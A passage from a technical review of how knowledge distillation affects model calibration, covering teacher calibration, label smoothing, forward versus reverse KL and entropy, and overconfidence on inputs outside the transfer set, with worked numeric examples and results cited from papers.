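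Hebbalaguppe and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a student can be better calibrated than its teacher, although they write that distilling a well-calibrated student from an uncalibrated teacher is impossible. They trained a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and distilled it into a network of the same design. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.30 points to 0.99, while accuracy stayed at 89.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, ECE fell from 13.72 points to 4.20 and accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.3%. Because the two networks have the same design and training data, the teacher also serves as the undistilled control.

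The papers' tables include six comparisons between an undistilled model and the student of an ordinary, uncalibrated teacher. The student had the lower ECE in all of them except the one with the small WideResNet. A student can therefore copy its teacher's overconfidence and still be better calibrated than if it had been trained on labels alone.

Repeated distillation also weakens the first teacher's influence. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues distilled a ResNet through six generations, using each student as the next teacher. They ran one series starting from an uncalibrated teacher and another from a calibrated one, and the difference between the two shrank with each generation. The theorem's formula predicts a similar decline, because each round multiplies the error in the sums by 1 − α. With α at 0.5, less than 2% of the original error would remain after six rounds.

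Imitating the teacher less closely may also help. In *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) added a projector, an extra layer used only during training that transforms the student's internal features before the loss compares them with the teacher's. They report that students trained with a projector were better calibrated, while students that matched the teacher directly were affected by its overconfidence. Students also differ from their teachers because of the loss itself.

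### Better accuracy from softer teachers

Much of the research on teacher calibration aims to make students more accurate, which is a separate benefit. Kim and colleagues distilled 17 teachers into each of two students on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy for one student and 90% for the other, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, which covers the probabilities of all classes and uses groups of equal size.

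These correlations could reflect other differences among the 17 teachers, such as their size or design. Softening a single teacher avoids that problem, and it produced smaller effects. Across six teacher-student pairs of similar design, student accuracy rose by between 0.1 and 1.0 points. The largest gain on CIFAR-100 with standard distillation was 2.2 points, and one pair lost 0.2. On ImageNet, a MobileNet trained with a standard teacher was 68.6% accurate, compared with 68.9% for one trained without a teacher. Softening the teacher raised the student's accuracy to 71.6%.

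It isn't clear that calibration causes these gains. The student's accuracy also improved when Kim and colleagues softened the teacher so far that it became underconfident. In the ResNet and ShuffleNet pair, softening raised the teacher's adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student still gained about one point of accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that an underconfident teacher balances the overconfident labels in the student's loss. If so, the best teacher for a given student may not be a calibrated one. Fan and colleagues also found that students did better when their teachers were better calibrated, but they varied calibration mainly through the distillation temperature, which also changes how soft the targets are.

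Fan and colleagues came closer to isolating calibration in a simulation where they could calculate the true class probabilities. They trained one network on those probabilities and an identical one on single labels, five times each. With ten classes, average accuracy was 89.8% with true probabilities and 89.1% with labels. The main benefit of true probabilities was more consistent accuracy across runs. It ranged from 89.5% to 90.3%, compared with 87.1% to 90.9% for labels, so the best single run used labels.

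Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, roughly halved the expected calibration error of several teachers on CIFAR-10. Most students became more accurate, but only by fractions of a percentage point, and one lost 0.3 points. Yang and Song did not report the students' calibration.

### Correcting the teacher's errors as well as its confidence

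Softening all of a teacher's predictions evenly, as Kim and colleagues did, leaves its wrong answers ranked first. *Trust the uncertain teacher* proposes training the teacher with a loss that rewards a more even distribution on examples where the teacher gives the correct answer a low probability, and allows confident predictions on easy ones. If the teacher's first choice is still wrong, the method moves some of its probability to the correct answer before the student trains on the prediction. The amount moved is the smaller of half the wrong answer's probability and 70% of its lead over the correct answer. For example, if the teacher gives a wrong answer 80% and the correct one 15%, the method moves 40 percentage points, which puts the correct answer ahead by 55% to 40%.

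The researchers tested this on five text-classification datasets, with a 12-layer BERT language model as the teacher. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 types, a small student's accuracy rose from 80.8% with standard distillation to 91.2%. The average gain over the five datasets was about 4 points. The new teacher was less accurate than the original on Banking77, scoring 92.4% compared with 93.7%.

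The effect on calibration is less favorable than the paper's main results suggest. The main text reports ECE only for wrong answers. Accuracy on those is zero, so the figure is just the student's mean confidence when it is wrong. An appendix gives ECE for all answers. The table compares the method with AD-KD, an earlier distillation method.

| Dataset | Confidence when wrong: new method | AD-KD | ECE on all answers: new method | AD-KD |
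|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 28% | 79% | 35.9 points | 3.9 points |
| CLINC150 | 24% | 73% | 39.4 points | 2.1 points |
| TREC | 57% | 95% | 18.2 points | 2.1 points |
| MASSIVE | 59% | 83% | 10.1 points | 7.4 points |
| AG News | 80% | 87% | 6.1 points | 2.7 points |

The student is much less confident when it is wrong, but also much too unsure when it is right. On Banking77, it answers more than 90% of questions correctly, but its mean confidence is probably below 60%. Its Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, was worse than AD-KD's on four of the five datasets. This underconfidence is still poor calibration, though the paper describes it as safer than overconfidence. That may be true where false alarms do little harm.

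The student's confidence is more useful for ranking answers. On Banking77, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for standard distillation. This would help someone choose which answers to check, even though the student's percentages are too low.

### The dispute over label smoothing

Label smoothing is one of the simplest ways to make a teacher less confident. It lowers the 100% in each training label, often to 90%, and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With three classes, the target for a photograph of a BMW is 90% for "car" and 5% each for "garbage truck" and "carrot". The equal shares remove the distinction between truck and carrot that soft targets are supposed to convey.

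Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trace the dispute to Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, who found in 2019 that teachers trained with label smoothing produced less accurate students. Shen and colleagues questioned in 2021 whether label smoothing and distillation were incompatible. Chandrasegaran and colleagues argued in 2022 that the harm arises at high distillation temperatures, which push similar classes closer together in the student's internal features.

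Hebbalaguppe and colleagues attribute the damage to label smoothing rather than to distillation itself. They plotted the internal features of small students for photographs of bowls, plates and willow trees. With a label-smoothed teacher, the features for bowls and plates merged as the temperature rose to 20, but with an MDCA teacher they stayed apart. MDCA works like label smoothing whose strength varies by example, so it can preserve more of the resemblance between classes. The plots cover only a few classes, but they fit the temperature explanation.

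Part of the disagreement comes from using label smoothing as a stand-in for calibration. Applied directly to the small WideResNet, label smoothing gave an ECE of 1.30 points, nearly as good as the best distilled student, but on CIFAR-10 it raised MobileNetV2's ECE from 3.30 points to 7.10. The text classifier DistilBERT had an ECE of 2.70 points without a teacher, 5.33 with a label-smoothed teacher, and 1.41 with a temperature-scaled one. A bad result with a label-smoothed teacher is therefore weak evidence against calibrating teachers in general.

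### Calibrated teachers on shifted data

Most of these results come from test data much like the training data. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-100-C, which contains CIFAR-100 images corrupted at several levels of severity. They compared ResNet students of calibrated and uncalibrated teachers with models trained directly by other methods. Both kinds of student had the highest accuracy at every level. The calibrated teacher's student also had the best AUROC and nearly the lowest ECE, but a model trained with label smoothing and no teacher was slightly better calibrated. Calibrating the teacher seems to help on corrupted images, although a model can reach similar calibration without a teacher.

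*Trust the uncertain teacher* tested whether students trained on Banking77 could detect questions from other datasets, which fall outside their task. At a threshold that accepts 95% of banking questions, the new method's student wrongly accepted 24% of questions from CLINC150 and 20% from MASSIVE, compared with 30% from each for AD-KD. These rates depend only on how each student ranks the questions, so the new student's underconfidence on familiar questions doesn't worsen them. The comparison has no control model trained without distillation.

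The most direct test on unfamiliar text is an older one. In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on one classification dataset and tested it on others of the same type, such as different sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their teacher averaged the predictions of two temperature-scaled models.

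| Model | ECE on familiar data (points) | ECE on unfamiliar data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled control | 5.80 | 19.30 |
| Control with temperature scaling | 4.39 | 16.35 |
| Calibrated teacher | 4.51 | 15.39 |
| Student of calibrated teacher | 5.66 | 17.17 |
| Student, with revised use of temperature | 4.93 | 15.52 |

The student of the calibrated teacher was about 2 points better than the control on unfamiliar data. When Guo and colleagues left out the temperature scaling and kept only the averaging, the student's ECE was 19.89, no better than the control's, so the gain required calibrating the teacher's confidence. Applying temperature scaling to the control still worked better than standard distillation from the calibrated teacher.

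The revised method in the last row fixes a mismatch in standard distillation. A student that matches a calibrated target at a raised temperature becomes too confident when its temperature returns to 1. Guo and colleagues kept the student at a temperature of 1 throughout and chose the teacher's temperature to give the best Brier score on validation data. That brought the student almost level with its teacher. But the teacher's error was more than three times as large on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, so even a perfect copy would have been off by about 15 points on unfamiliar data.

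## How the training loss raises or lowers a student's confidence

A student can end up more or less confident than its teacher even when the teacher is well calibrated. A small model usually can't match all of its teacher's targets, so training produces a compromise whose confidence depends on the loss.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let p be the teacher's probabilities for one input and q the student's. Forward KL weights each answer by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's:

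Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)

If the teacher gives two answers 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%, forward KL is 1.61, because the student gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL is only 0.64, because the answer to which the student gives 99% is also likely under the teacher. If the teacher gives 99% and 1% and the student gives 50% each, the two values swap. Forward KL therefore penalizes overconfidence more than reverse KL does, and underconfidence less.

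Standard distillation uses forward KL. At a temperature of 1, the soft-target loss −Σ pₖ ln qₖ equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL.

Both losses are zero only when the student copies the teacher exactly. Zucchet and Linderman also show that when the student's probabilities are close to the teacher's on every token, the two losses change the student in almost the same way. The choice between them matters when the student starts far from its teacher or can't reproduce it.

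### Two inputs that the student can't tell apart

Suppose a small student classifier extracts the same features from a clear photograph of a cat and a blurry one, so it has to give both the same probabilities. On the clear photograph, the teacher gives 98% to "cat" and 1% each to "dog" and "fox". On the blurry one, the teacher gives 34% to "cat" and 33% each to "dog" and "fox".

Under forward KL, the best shared prediction is the ordinary average of the teacher's two distributions, which is 66% for "cat" and 17% for each of the others. Under reverse KL, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. The geometric mean is √(0.98 × 0.34) = 0.577 for "cat" and √(0.01 × 0.33) = 0.057 for each of the others. Dividing by the total of all three gives about 83% for "cat" and 8% for each of the others. The 1% probabilities for "dog" and "fox" on the clear photograph lower the geometric mean much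 more than the ordinary average.

| Model | "Cat" on the clear photo | "Cat" on the blurry photo | Entropy, clear (nats) | Entropy, blurry (nats) | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98% | 34% | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| Student, forward KL | 66% | 66% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Student, reverse KL | 83% | 83% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Forward KL raised the student's average entropy and reverse KL lowered it slightly, but both students are far too confident in their predictions for the blurry photograph. A student can be less confident than its teacher on average and still be overconfident on the inputs where the teacher is uncertain.

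### Why forward KL raises average entropy

Zucchet and Linderman prove that the rise under forward KL is general. At an optimum of the loss, averaging over the training inputs,

average H(q) = average H(p) + average KL(p‖q)

The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the divergence that training failed to remove.

The proof multiplies all of the student's logits z by 1 + ε, which makes every prediction slightly sharper or flatter. At an optimum, a tiny change of this kind can't alter the average loss to first order. For a single input, the rate of change is Σ qₖzₖ − Σ pₖzₖ, so these two sums must be equal on average. Each ln qₖ is zₖ minus a constant that is the same for every answer, so the equality also holds with ln qₖ in place of zₖ:

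average Σ qₖ ln qₖ = average Σ pₖ ln qₖ

The left side is the negative of the student's entropy, and the right side is the negative of the soft-target loss. That loss equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. In the example, the teacher's entropy of 0.61 plus the average forward KL of 0.27 gives a loss of 0.88.

The result requires a softmax output whose final layer can be rescaled and training that has run until the average loss is flat, but the student doesn't have to be close to the teacher. The result would hold for each input separately if the model could adjust how sharp its prediction is on one input without affecting the others. The cat classifier can't do this, and its entropy on the blurry photograph is 0.88 nats, compared with the teacher's 1.10.

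Ordinary language-model training is a special case. Each next token in the text is a sample from an unknown distribution that acts as the teacher, so by the identity, a fully trained model's average entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion), and found that entropy and loss matched closely at the end of pretraining. They conclude that pretrained models tend to assign probability to tokens that the data would rule out, rather than being overconfident about likely ones. The cat example shows that this can be true on average but false in many individual contexts.

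A student's confidence can rise during distillation without contradicting the identity, because the identity compares the student with its teacher, not with its own earlier state. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models even though the loss was a form of forward KL, because the fine-tuning text was more predictable.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy

There is no such identity for reverse KL. Its usual effect is easier to see with the formula rearranged:

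KL(q‖p) = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ − H(q)

The first term is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's top answer, while the second term favors high entropy. The first term usually dominates when the teacher gives one answer a much higher probability than the others, so the student becomes more certain. When the teacher's probabilities are nearly even, the first term is almost the same however the student distributes its probability, so the second term raises the student's entropy.

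The next table repeats the two-input calculation for three different teachers.

| Teacher's probabilities on the two inputs | Teacher's average entropy | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98/1/1 and 34/33/33 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 50/30/20 and 20/30/50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 98/1/1 and 1/98/1 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

In the middle row, where the teacher is mildly confident, forward and reverse KL have almost the same effect. In the last row, the teacher puts nearly all its probability on a different answer each time, so the student has to split its probability between those answers. Reverse KL then raises the student's entropy even more than forward KL does.

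Zucchet and Linderman found the same dependence in a simulated language model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The student was a single layer of weights that had to reproduce a separate teacher distribution for each context, a random list of 128 numbers. With few contexts, the student matched the teacher's entropy under both forward and reverse KL. With more contexts, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. When there were too many contexts or the teacher's probabilities were too even, reverse KL also raised the student's entropy.

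For a nearly uniform teacher, they show that both losses lead to approximately the same solution, and that the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by about

(1 − h/n) · (ln d − average H(p))

Here h is the length of each context's code, n is the number of contexts and d is the size of the vocabulary. When h is 128 and n is 2,048, the student loses fifteen sixteenths of the teacher's preference, measured by how far the entropy falls below that of a uniform distribution.

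A method's effect on confidence also depends on implementation choices, so knowing that it uses reverse KL is not enough to predict that effect. Developers can mix the two divergences. In the simulation, shifting the mixture toward reverse KL lowered entropy smoothly early in training, but by the end the drop was abrupt. To save memory, many systems also compare only the most likely tokens. They then either combine the remaining probability into one extra category or discard it and rescale the probabilities they kept. These options changed the student's entropy considerably, and the direction of the change depended on whether the teacher or the student selected the tokens.

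### Entropy in distilled language models

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with text written by the student, so a fall in entropy could come from either. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two effects by distilling three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a 0.6-billion-parameter one on math problems. For each teacher, they tested both forward and reverse KL on text written by the teacher and on text written by the student. Across the twelve runs, forward KL always raised the student's entropy and reverse KL always lowered it. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of loss had two to three times as large an effect. They ran each setting only once, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

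Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used reverse KL to distill the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one. They then had both models answer problems from AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, and counted the tokens with an entropy of at least 1.0 (three equally likely options would give 1.10). These made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's.

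The figures come from each model's own answers, so the difference may be partly due to the student writing text with fewer real choices in it. Zucchet and Linderman also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher-written answers, which removes this effect, and reverse KL lowered entropy there too. Jin and colleagues give no figure for an undistilled control, so we can't tell from the 6.8% how much of the shortfall came from distillation.

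In a small simulation, reverse KL gave an unsteady training signal when the teacher was unsure. The student chose among 80 options, and for each one it sampled, it received a reward equal to the teacher's log probability for that option minus its own. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and about 84 times with an uncertain one. With the uncertain teacher, the student ended up concentrated on a few of the teacher's favored options.

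Their remedy keeps reverse KL on every token and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds a threshold:

L = L_reverse + α · 1[H(p) > 0.8] · KL(p‖q)

The bracket equals 1 when the teacher is unsure and 0 otherwise, and Jin and colleagues set α to 1. Once training had settled, the extra term applied to about 15% to 20% of tokens and added about 4.5% to the time per training step. The student's share of high-entropy tokens moved much closer to the teacher's. Accuracy on six math benchmarks rose by an average of 1 to 2 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The share of problems the student solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter student and 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

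A simpler fix, an entropy bonus that rewards the student for being uncertain in general, kept average entropy about as high as the mixed loss did. But that student matched the teacher less well on the tokens where the teacher was unsure, and it was less accurate on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems (66.9% against 68.7%). Adding forward KL to a random 20% of tokens also gave lower accuracy than the mixed loss (67.3%). The student has to be uncertain on the right tokens, and average entropy doesn't measure that. Jin and colleagues report accuracy and diversity but not calibration, so it is unclear whether the mixed loss makes a student's confidence in its final answers more accurate.

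### Exaggerated confidence in students of equal size

A student can differ from its teacher even when it has the capacity to copy it. The main evidence comes from *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023), which compared teachers and students on image and text classification. Most of the students trained only on soft targets, and many had the same design as their teacher. For each example, the researchers plotted the student's probability for the teacher's chosen label against the teacher's own probability for that label.

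On image test sets, when the teacher gave its chosen label a low probability, the student tended to give that label an even lower one. This effect appeared in all 18 image settings, though it was weak in some. On text, the main effect was that students gave even higher probabilities to labels the teacher already strongly favored.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured this exaggeration by converting the probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a straight line to the student's values against the teacher's. A slope above 1 means the student stretches the differences in the teacher's confidence. With a slope of 1.2 and a line through even odds, a teacher's 90% would become 93% in the student, and its 30% would become 27%. For images, with student and teacher of the same design, slopes on test data ranged from 1.13 to 1.37 among the quarter of examples where the teacher was least sure.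 For text, among the quarter where the teacher was most sure, the slope was above 1 in only 7 of 12 settings. Two of those slopes were 1.01 and 1.02, and another was 21.5, which suggests the fit is sometimes unreliable. The evidence for upward exaggeration is therefore much weaker than the evidence for downward exaggeration.

The downward pattern also doesn't mean the student was less confident in its own answers. A student that gives the teacher's label a probability of 10% might give another label 85%. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the affected examples were mostly ones that the teacher, the student, or both got wrong. The students corrected some of their teachers' mistakes and made new ones. When the researchers plotted the probability of the correct label instead, the downward pattern on test data became much weaker and in some settings disappeared.

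Their explanation is based on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks. In linear regression, gradient descent learns patterns along which the inputs vary a lot before patterns along which they vary little. If λ measures that variation, a model trained for time t has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the pattern. A student that trains for time t on the outputs of a teacher that stopped at time T has learned only

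(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

The student's targets lack whatever the teacher hadn't yet learned, and the student falls short of those targets in the same way. If a strong pattern has λ = 3, a weak one has λ = 0.5, and each model trains for one unit of time, the student learns 90% of the strong pattern and 15% of the weak one. When the teacher had learned 90% of the strong pattern, it had learned 32% of the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the student always lags the teacher on weaker patterns in this sense.

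Models often use weak patterns to fit unusual or mislabeled examples, so a student that neglects these patterns should fit those examples less closely. The researchers tested this by giving 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabeled images, and the student had even less. The student also classified 72.7% of test images correctly, compared with 69.8% for a teacher of the same design, so departing from the teacher was useful in this case.

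The account is less complete for real networks. In linear regression, the student would match its teacher with enough training, but in two image experiments the exaggeration remained after roughly twice the usual training. The researchers checked the order in which models learn patterns only on small image models, so the upward exaggeration in text classifiers has no tested explanation.

### Temperature can reverse the effect of forward KL

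Nagarajan and colleagues used soft targets, a form of forward KL, yet some of their students became more confident. This is consistent with the entropy identity, which is an average, so a student can be less certain than its teacher overall but more certain on the examples where the teacher was already sure. The identity also describes probabilities at the training temperature, which may differ from the one in use.

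In the cat example, at a temperature of 4, the teacher's probability for "cat" is 61% on the clear photograph and 33% on the blurry one. Forward KL trains the student to give the average, 47%. At a temperature of 1, the same student gives "cat" 84%, about as much as the reverse-KL student. At very high temperatures, training in effect averages the teacher's logits, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Raising the temperature can therefore make a loss increase the student's confidence when it would otherwise reduce it. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues got better calibration by keeping the student at a temperature of 1.

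Temperature doesn't fully explain Nagarajan and colleagues' results, though. They trained two groups of text classifiers at a temperature of 1, and some of those also had slopes above 1.

### Entropy and calibration

A change in a student's entropy doesn't show whether its calibration has improved. Suppose the teacher's probabilities in the cat example are the true ones, so "cat" is correct for 98% of clear photographs and 34% of blurry ones. Every student below always answers "cat", so each is right 66% of the time on an equal mix of clear and blurry photographs.

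| Training of the student | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 66% | 66% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Forward KL at a temperature of 4 | 84% | 66% | 18 points | 0.55 |
| Reverse KL | 83% | 66% | 17 points | 0.56 |
| Teacher's top choice as a hard label | near 100% | 66% | about 34 points | near 0 |

The teacher's average entropy is 0.61. The reverse-KL student comes much closer to that than the forward-KL student does, but it is 17 points overconfident, while the forward-KL student's confidence matches its accuracy. Matching a teacher's average entropy is therefore a poor test of calibration. A student that can't distinguish all the cases its teacher can should be less certain than its teacher.

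Busbridge and colleagues found a contrast like the one between the first and last rows when they compared small language models trained on the teacher's full distribution with those trained only on its top choice. The top-choice students' calibration error shrank as the teacher grew, probably because a larger teacher's top choice is right more often.

The size of the teacher also affects how well the student can follow it. Busbridge and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher improved. The student's confidence matched the teacher's when the student was confident, but with larger teachers the two differed systematically when the student was less confident. If these students were close to an optimum, the entropy identity implies that their entropy also exceeded the teacher's by a growing amount. They would then be more uncertain than their teachers,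 but not necessarily underconfident about their own accuracy.

Nearly all of these measurements come from familiar data. The students in the Qwen3 experiments trained on math and had their entropy measured on math, and Busbridge and colleagues tested on text from the same collection they used for training. Jin and colleagues did test their students on science questions and general instructions, but reported only how good the answers were. The entropy identity covers only the data a model has just trained on. After fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models' entropy no longer matched their loss on the original pretraining text.

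The forward-KL student in the cat example has no gap between confidence and accuracy only because clear and blurry photographs are equally common. If all the photographs are blurry, its confidence stays at 66% while its accuracy falls to 34%, a gap of 32 points. The reverse-KL student's gap becomes 49 points.

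## Inputs that the training examples did not cover

The distillation loss compares a student with its teacher only on inputs in the transfer set. On other inputs, the student's confidence depends on its design, its starting weights and the patterns it learned from familiar inputs. Li and Hoiem describe a distilled student's predictions on unfamiliar inputs as unconstrained, so its confidence can be too high or too low.

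### A student that matches its teacher on every training input

Suppose a model chooses between two answers using two features, x₁ and x₂. Its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it gives the first answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The teacher's weights are (2, −2), so a positive x₂ lowers the probability of the first answer. x₂ is always zero in the transfer set.

For each example, the derivative of the soft-target loss with respect to a weight is (s − t) times the matching feature, where s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities. If x₂ is zero in every training example, the derivative for w₂ is always zero and training never changes w₂. A student whose weights start at zero therefore ends with weights (2, 0).

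| Input (x₁, x₂) | Teacher with weights (2, −2) | Student with weights (2, 0) | Another teacher, with weights (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the transfer set | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| (−1, 0), in the transfer set | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| (1, 1), unfamiliar | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| (3, 3), unfamiliar | 50% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The student matches its teacher exactly on the transfer set but gives 88% on (1, 1), where the teacher gives 50%. A teacher with weights (2, 4) would have produced the same soft targets and therefore the same student, which would then be less confident than its teacher on (1, 1). When the transfer set has poor coverage, training does not control the student's confidence on the inputs left out, and whether that confidence is too high depends on how the missing feature would have changed the teacher's prediction.

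The student's confidence on (1, 1) also depends on the starting value of w₂, which is a matter of chance. The student would give 95% if w₂ had started at 1 and 73% if it had started at −1. Tests on inputs like those in the transfer set could not distinguish these two students. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would pull w₂ toward zero and bring both students closer to 88%, but the data don't support that figure any more than the others.

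Adding the input (1, 1) to the transfer set, with the teacher's 50% as its target, would fix the problem, because only the weights (2, −2) fit both that target and the old ones. The teacher provides the target, so the added data can be unlabeled.

The fix depends on how much the teacher has learned about x₂. If the teacher had trained on the same inputs as the student, its −2 would be as arbitrary as the student's 0, and copying it would be pointless. In many distillation experiments, the two models do train on the same images. The teacher's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs then has to come from another source, such as disagreement among the networks in an ensemble.

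The problem is less severe in real networks than in this example because familiar and unfamiliar inputs share features, as threes and the other digits did for Hinton and colleagues' student model.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

The student in the example becomes nearly certain at (3, 3), although it has learned nothing about that part of the input space. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this happens in a large class of neural networks. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its logits are weighted sums of the input features plus a constant, as in a linear model.

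If an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns those differences into near-certainty:

confidence at αx → 100% as α → ∞

This holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The exceptions include inputs on the diagonal in the example, where the teacher's two features cancel and its confidence stays at 50% however far out the input lies. Off the diagonal, its confidence rises from 88% at (3, 2) to nearly 100% at (30, 20).

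A higher temperature doesn't prevent this. Dividing the logits by 2 means an input has to be roughly twice as far away to produce the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 100% as the distance grows.

The theorem applies equally to teachers, students and networks trained without a teacher, so it can't explain why a student would be more confident than an undistilled control. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues note, however, that the same technique can in principle produce high-confidence predictions on images too.

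They also show that a network's confidence on inputs far from the training data depends on the type of network. A radial basis function network scores an input by its distance from the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

Hein and colleagues change the training data to reduce overconfidence in ordinary networks. They fill half of each training batch with noise images and penalize the network's highest class probability on those images. A stronger version finds the point near each noise image where the network is most confident and applies the penalty there. They report that this lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. Distillation could also use extra inputs, with the teacher's predictions as targets instead of equal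 probabilities for all classes.

### An ensemble and its student on street numbers

In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, Englesson and Azizpour (2019) tested whether a student retains its teacher's uncertainty on unfamiliar images. The teacher was an ensemble of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, and the student was a single network of the same design. The student trained only on the ensemble's soft targets at a temperature of 1. On familiar test images, it roughly matched the ensemble in log loss and Brier score.

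The researchers then showed both models photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. None of the ten available answers is right for these images. The entropy histograms showed that the student was more confident than the ensemble.

Englesson and Azizpour narrowed the difference by changing the labels on altered images. Developers often enlarge a training set by adding cropped and mirrored copies of its photographs. In the standard version of the experiment, each altered image kept the teacher's prediction for the original. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" 95% for a whole photograph but only 60% for a crop that cuts off the dog's head. The standard method trains the student to give 95% for both, while the new method runs the teacher on the crop and uses 60% as the crop's target. Students trained with the new method had entropy histograms closer to the ensemble's on the street numbers,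 although their transfer set still contained no street numbers.

The paper doesn't report testing an undistilled network on the street numbers, so its results can't show that distillation made the student overconfident. Any single network might be more confident than the ensemble, whether or not it was distilled, because the ensemble averages networks that may disagree. Testing one member of the ensemble on the same photographs would have helped to show whether distillation was the cause.

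The evidence for the labeling method doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing one student with another. But it consists only of histograms for one unfamiliar dataset, without a numerical score. The comparison also uses the ensemble as the standard, and an ensemble can be overconfident about images that have no right answer.

### Unlabeled images

Li and Hoiem tried to improve coverage directly. Their teacher was an ensemble of ten image classifiers, which they distilled once in the standard way and once with extra unlabeled images, about a quarter as many as the familiar training images. The extra images were related to each task but didn't overlap with the test images. For example, they used celebrity photographs for a classifier that judged a person's gender. The table gives the ECE on unfamiliar images, calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

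| ECE on unfamiliar images (points) | Single model | Single model with temperature scaling | Standard student | Student with unlabeled images | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from other age groups | 10.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Other breeds of cats and dogs | 7.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Other animal species | 18.7 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Objects from another photo collection | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

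The unlabeled images improved calibration by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the first three tasks. On faces, the student was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble. The fourth task left little room for improvement because the two photo collections were so similar.

Distillation did less well on other measures. On familiar cats and dogs, the student trained with unlabeled images had an error rate of about 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for the single model. On unfamiliar breeds, its log loss was 27% lower than the single model's, but temperature scaling alone reduced the single model's log loss by 30%. Li and Hoiem conclude that neither form of distillation consistently beats a single model with temperature scaling, which takes much less computation to produce.

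The small gains don't rule out poor coverage as a cause of overconfidence, because the unlabeled images may have left out the features that mattered. The test faces belonged to people under 18 or over 59, and a collection of celebrity photographs may contain few people of those ages. A developer who doesn't know which inputs the student will receive has the same difficulty choosing unlabeled data that covers them.

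### Synthetic images and fidelity

Stanton and colleagues enlarged the transfer set with up to 50,000 synthetic images from a generator trained to imitate CIFAR-100. When the student had the same design as its teacher, adding synthetic images made it agree with the teacher more often on test images but lowered its accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher with a small transfer set, and it lost that advantage as agreement rose. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than the student, adding images raised agreement and slightly raised the student's accuracy.

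Imitating an ensemble more closely seemed to improve a student's calibration. Stanton and colleagues report that among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

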